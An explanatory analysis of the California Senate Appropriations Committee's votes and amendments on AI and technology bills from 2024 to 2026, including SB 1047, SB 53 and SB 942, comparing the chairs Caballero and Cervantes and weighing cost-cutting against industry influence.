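Caballero voted for SB 53 in Judiciary on 8 April, in Appropriations on 23 May and on the Senate floor on 28 May. All three votes were on versions without the transparency duties. The bill's published history gives only the total for the Senate's final vote, 29–8, so it does not show how she voted on the finished law.

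Caballero has made no known public statement on the merits of SB 53. Her remarks on it at the two committee hearings were procedural. On 23 May she used the name CalCompute but did not mention whistleblowers or AI safety.

Newsom signed the final text, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

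## Other AI and technology bills, 2024 to 2026

Caballero's committee passed both SB 1047 and SB 53 with amendments and no votes against either bill. It also passed most other AI bills. On 16 May 2024 it passed six of the seven bills with "artificial intelligence" in their titles, including SB 1047. On 23 May 2025 it passed three of six such bills.

Searching for AI bills by title exaggerates the drop because it misses relevant bills. Six more bills in 2025 dealt with AI or automated decisions under other titles: SB 7, SB 53, SB 243, SB 420, SB 813 and SB 833. With those included, the committee held four of twelve, close to its overall rate of 29% that day.

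### May 2024

The table covers the main technology bills apart from SB 1047. The votes come from the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results May 16, 2024* (2024), and the changes come from Caballero's announcements in the CalMatters transcript.

| Bill (2024) | Subject | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 892 (Padilla) | AI in public contracts | 7–0 | None |
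| SB 893 (Padilla) | California AI research hub | 7–0 | None |
| SB 1120 (Becker) | Health insurers' coverage decisions | 7–0 | None |
| SB 976 (Skinner) | Children's addiction to social media | 5–2 | None |
| SB 896 (Dodd) | AI accountability | 7–0 | Automated decision provisions removed |
| SB 1288 (Becker) | AI working group for public schools | 7–0 | Fewer meetings, teleconferencing allowed |
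| SB 942 (Becker) | AI transparency | 5–0 | State registry removed |
| SB 915 (Cortese) | Local rules for autonomous vehicles | 5–2 | Fewer cities covered, bans on the vehicles prohibited |
| SB 1446 (Smallwood-Cuevas) | Self-checkout and similar technology in shops | 5–2 | Clarifications |
| SB 1327 (Glazer) | Levy on data extraction to fund local news | 4–2 | Terms defined, funding shares revised |
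| SB 970 (Ashby) | Artificial intelligence technology | Held | – |
| SB 1228 (Padilla) | Checking the identity of online users | Held | – |

SB 942 is the closest match to SB 1047. Caballero announced an amendment to remove a registry at the Department of Technology, which would also have housed SB 1047's Frontier Model Division. She then called a separate roll, and the bill passed 5–0, as SB 1047 did. One difference is that she did not attribute the SB 942 amendment to the bill's author, whereas the deletion from SB 1047 was probably an author's amendment.

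The five 7–0 votes in the table are weaker evidence of senators' views, because Caballero copied the roll call from the bill on product packaging for all of them. The first roll call on SB 1327 was inconclusive, so Caballero left the vote open, and the bill finished with four ayes, the minimum needed to pass.

The committee passed all three bills in the table by Josh Becker, one of its members, but held SB 970 by Angelique Ashby, who was also a member. Caballero gave no reason. Ashby tried again the next year with SB 11 (Ashby, 2025), which had the same title. The committee passed it 6–0 after an author's amendment deleted a "rebuttable presumption", a rule under which a court accepts something as true unless the other side disproves it.

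### "An inexact process"

On 15 August 2024, the committee held AB 1814 (Ting, 2024), according to CapRadio, a public radio broadcaster in Sacramento. The bill would have barred police from using facial recognition as the basis for an arrest. The committee advanced an Assembly bill by Buffy Wicks to make online platforms pay media outlets for their content.

During a budget deficit, Caballero told CapRadio that the committee had to look carefully for less expensive bills and, in many cases, offer amendments to reduce costs. "It's an inexact process, but that's what we were trying to do," she said. She was speaking about that day's bills in general, not about AI or SB 1047, which was then before Wicks's committee in the Assembly.

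Her description fits the committee's uneven treatment of similar proposals. In 2024 it passed SB 1288, a bill to create a working group on AI in schools, after the author agreed to fewer meetings. In 2025 it held SB 579 (Padilla), which would have created a working group on AI and mental health. Caballero did not explain why only the first group was worth the money.

### May 2025

The 2025 results, as the Senate Appropriations Committee recorded them, fall into these groups:

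| Result on 23 May 2025 | Bills |
|---|---|
| Passed unchanged, 6–0 | SB 503 (Weber Pierson), AI in health care; SB 833 (McNerney), human oversight of automated systems in critical infrastructure |
| Passed unchanged, 5–0 | SB 243 (Padilla), companion chatbots |
| Passed unchanged, 5–1 | SB 7 (McNerney), automated decisions at work; SB 238 (Smallwood-Cuevas), workplace surveillance; SB 52 (Pérez), SB 295 (Hurtado) and SB 384 (Wahab), pricing algorithms |
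| Passed with changes | SB 11 (Ashby), AI technology, 6–0; SB 524 (Arreguín), police use of AI, 5–1; SB 420 (Padilla), automated decision systems, 4–1 |
| Held | SB 44 (Umberg), neural data; SB 366 (Smallwood-Cuevas), AI and employment; SB 468 (Becker), personal information in high-risk AI systems; SB 579 (Padilla), AI and mental health; SB 813 (McNerney), private bodies to certify AI |

The committee placed SB 7 on the suspense file on 19 May 2025, along with SB 238 and SB 295 (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results May 19, 2025*, 2025). Four days later, the committee passed SB 7 without amendment. Caballero applied the vote from an insurance bill to SB 7. Kelly Seyarto, the only Republican present, had opposed the insurance bill.

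SB 243, on companion chatbots, had its own roll call and passed 5–0 without amendment. SB 420 also had a separate vote and received four ayes, the minimum required. The committee had five Democrats, so at least one did not vote for the bill.

Seyarto was counted as an aye in the 6–0 vote on SB 53 and on SB 11 and SB 833, but as a no on SB 7, SB 238 and all three bills on pricing algorithms. At this hearing, the parties divided more over bills regulating how employers, landlords and sellers use software than over the early version of SB 53, the frontier AI bill.

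Caballero announced SB 813, one of the bills held that day, as a two-year bill "per the Committee", which left it eligible for a vote in January 2026. She said two-year bills needed more work with interested groups and the administration. According to CalMatters, she made no such announcement for SB 366, SB 468 or SB 579, which were also held.

### The 2026 hearing under Cervantes

Sabrina Cervantes's first May suspense hearing as chair is a useful comparison because the other six members had all served under Caballero in May 2025. Several authors also returned to subjects the committee had already considered. The 2026 votes below are from the committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results May 14, 2026* (2026).

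| Subject and author | Under Caballero | Under Cervantes, 14 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions at work (McNerney) | SB 7 (2025): 5–1, unchanged | SB 947: 5–2, amended |
| AI and mental health (Padilla) | SB 579 (2025): held | SB 903: 7–0, unchanged |
| Companion chatbots (Padilla) | SB 243 (2025): 5–0, unchanged | SB 1119: 6–0, unchanged |
| AI transparency (Becker) | SB 942 (2024): 5–0, registry removed | SB 1000: 5–0, unchanged |
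| Number plate readers (Cervantes) | SB 274 (2025): 5–1, amended | SB 1013: 5–2, amended |

Most of the results are similar. SB 947 probably drew an extra no vote because Megan Dahle, the second Republican, attended the 2026 hearing after missing the one in 2025, not because opposition had grown. The votes on license plate readers changed in the same way.

SB 903 (Padilla, 2026) did better than SB 579, but SB 903 concerned mental health professionals and AI, while SB 579 would have set up a working group. The California Senate Appropriations Committee had voted 7–0 on 4 May to place each of SB 903 and SB 947 on the suspense file, according to its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results May 4, 2026* (2026).

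Neither Republican on the committee voted no on SB 1000 (Becker, 2026). The CalMatters transcript shows that one of them, apparently Seyarto judging by the order of the roll call, answered "not voting". The committee's two Republicans in 2024 had no recorded vote on SB 1047 either.

The committee still stopped some technology bills. It held SB 1104 (Cabaldon, 2026), on deleting personal data kept by data brokers, although Christopher Cabaldon sat on the committee. It also held SB 1142 (Becker, 2026), the Digital Dignity Act. Cervantes explained the day's decisions much as Caballero had, saying the committee had made difficult choices "to mitigate cost".

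### Did the committee cut state offices and duties?

The committee may have amended the bills to reduce the work they would have given the state. SB 942, which lost its registry, and SB 1047, which lost some provisions on the Frontier Model Division, both fit this explanation well. The amendments to SB 1288 made a smaller saving of the same kind by reducing the number of meetings for its schools working group.

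The committee removed state agencies' duties from bills on many subjects. On 16 May 2024, Caballero announced an amendment to SB 1100 (Portantino, 2024), on discrimination over driving licences and car ownership, that deleted enforcement by the Civil Rights Department. A year later the committee removed a California Highway Patrol information campaign from SB 586 (Jones, 2025), on off-road electric motorcycles. The cut to the Frontier Model Division was therefore a common type of amendment, and is weak evidence that the committee objected to AI regulation in particular.

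Removing state work was one of the committee's usual ways to make a bill cheaper, but it did not do this every time. The committee left the AI research hub in SB 893 and the contract standards in SB 892 unchanged, and SB 53 kept its consortium to plan CalCompute. Some amendments had little to do with state costs, such as the one deleting the presumption in SB 11. The committee also amended SB 524 (Arreguín, 2025) to require police officers to sign final reports.

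### Did industry opposition decide the outcome?

Industry opposition did not always stop a bill. The committee passed SB 1047 eight days after ten business groups wrote to oppose it. It also passed without changes several bills that regulated companies directly, including SB 976 on social media, SB 7 on automated decisions at work, and the three bills on pricing algorithms. But it held SB 579, which would have created a working group on AI and mental health and placed little burden on companies.

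Business may have had more influence on the content of bills. The author's amendment to SB 915 (Cortese, 2024) limited local regulation of autonomous vehicles to the 15 largest cities, though neighbouring jurisdictions could adopt similar rules, and prohibited bans on the vehicles. The committee lowered the civil penalties for corporations in SB 763 (Hurtado, 2025), a bill on conspiracies against trade. Both changes helped companies, and neither had an obvious benefit for the state budget. Lobbying may explain the changes, but an author or a committee member could have wanted them for other reasons.

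The held bills are the hardest to explain. The committee held SB 468 without a vote or a stated reason. The bill would have created a duty to protect personal information in high-risk AI systems. Companies had a reason to oppose it, but enforcing the duty could also have cost the state money, and either could explain the committee's decision.
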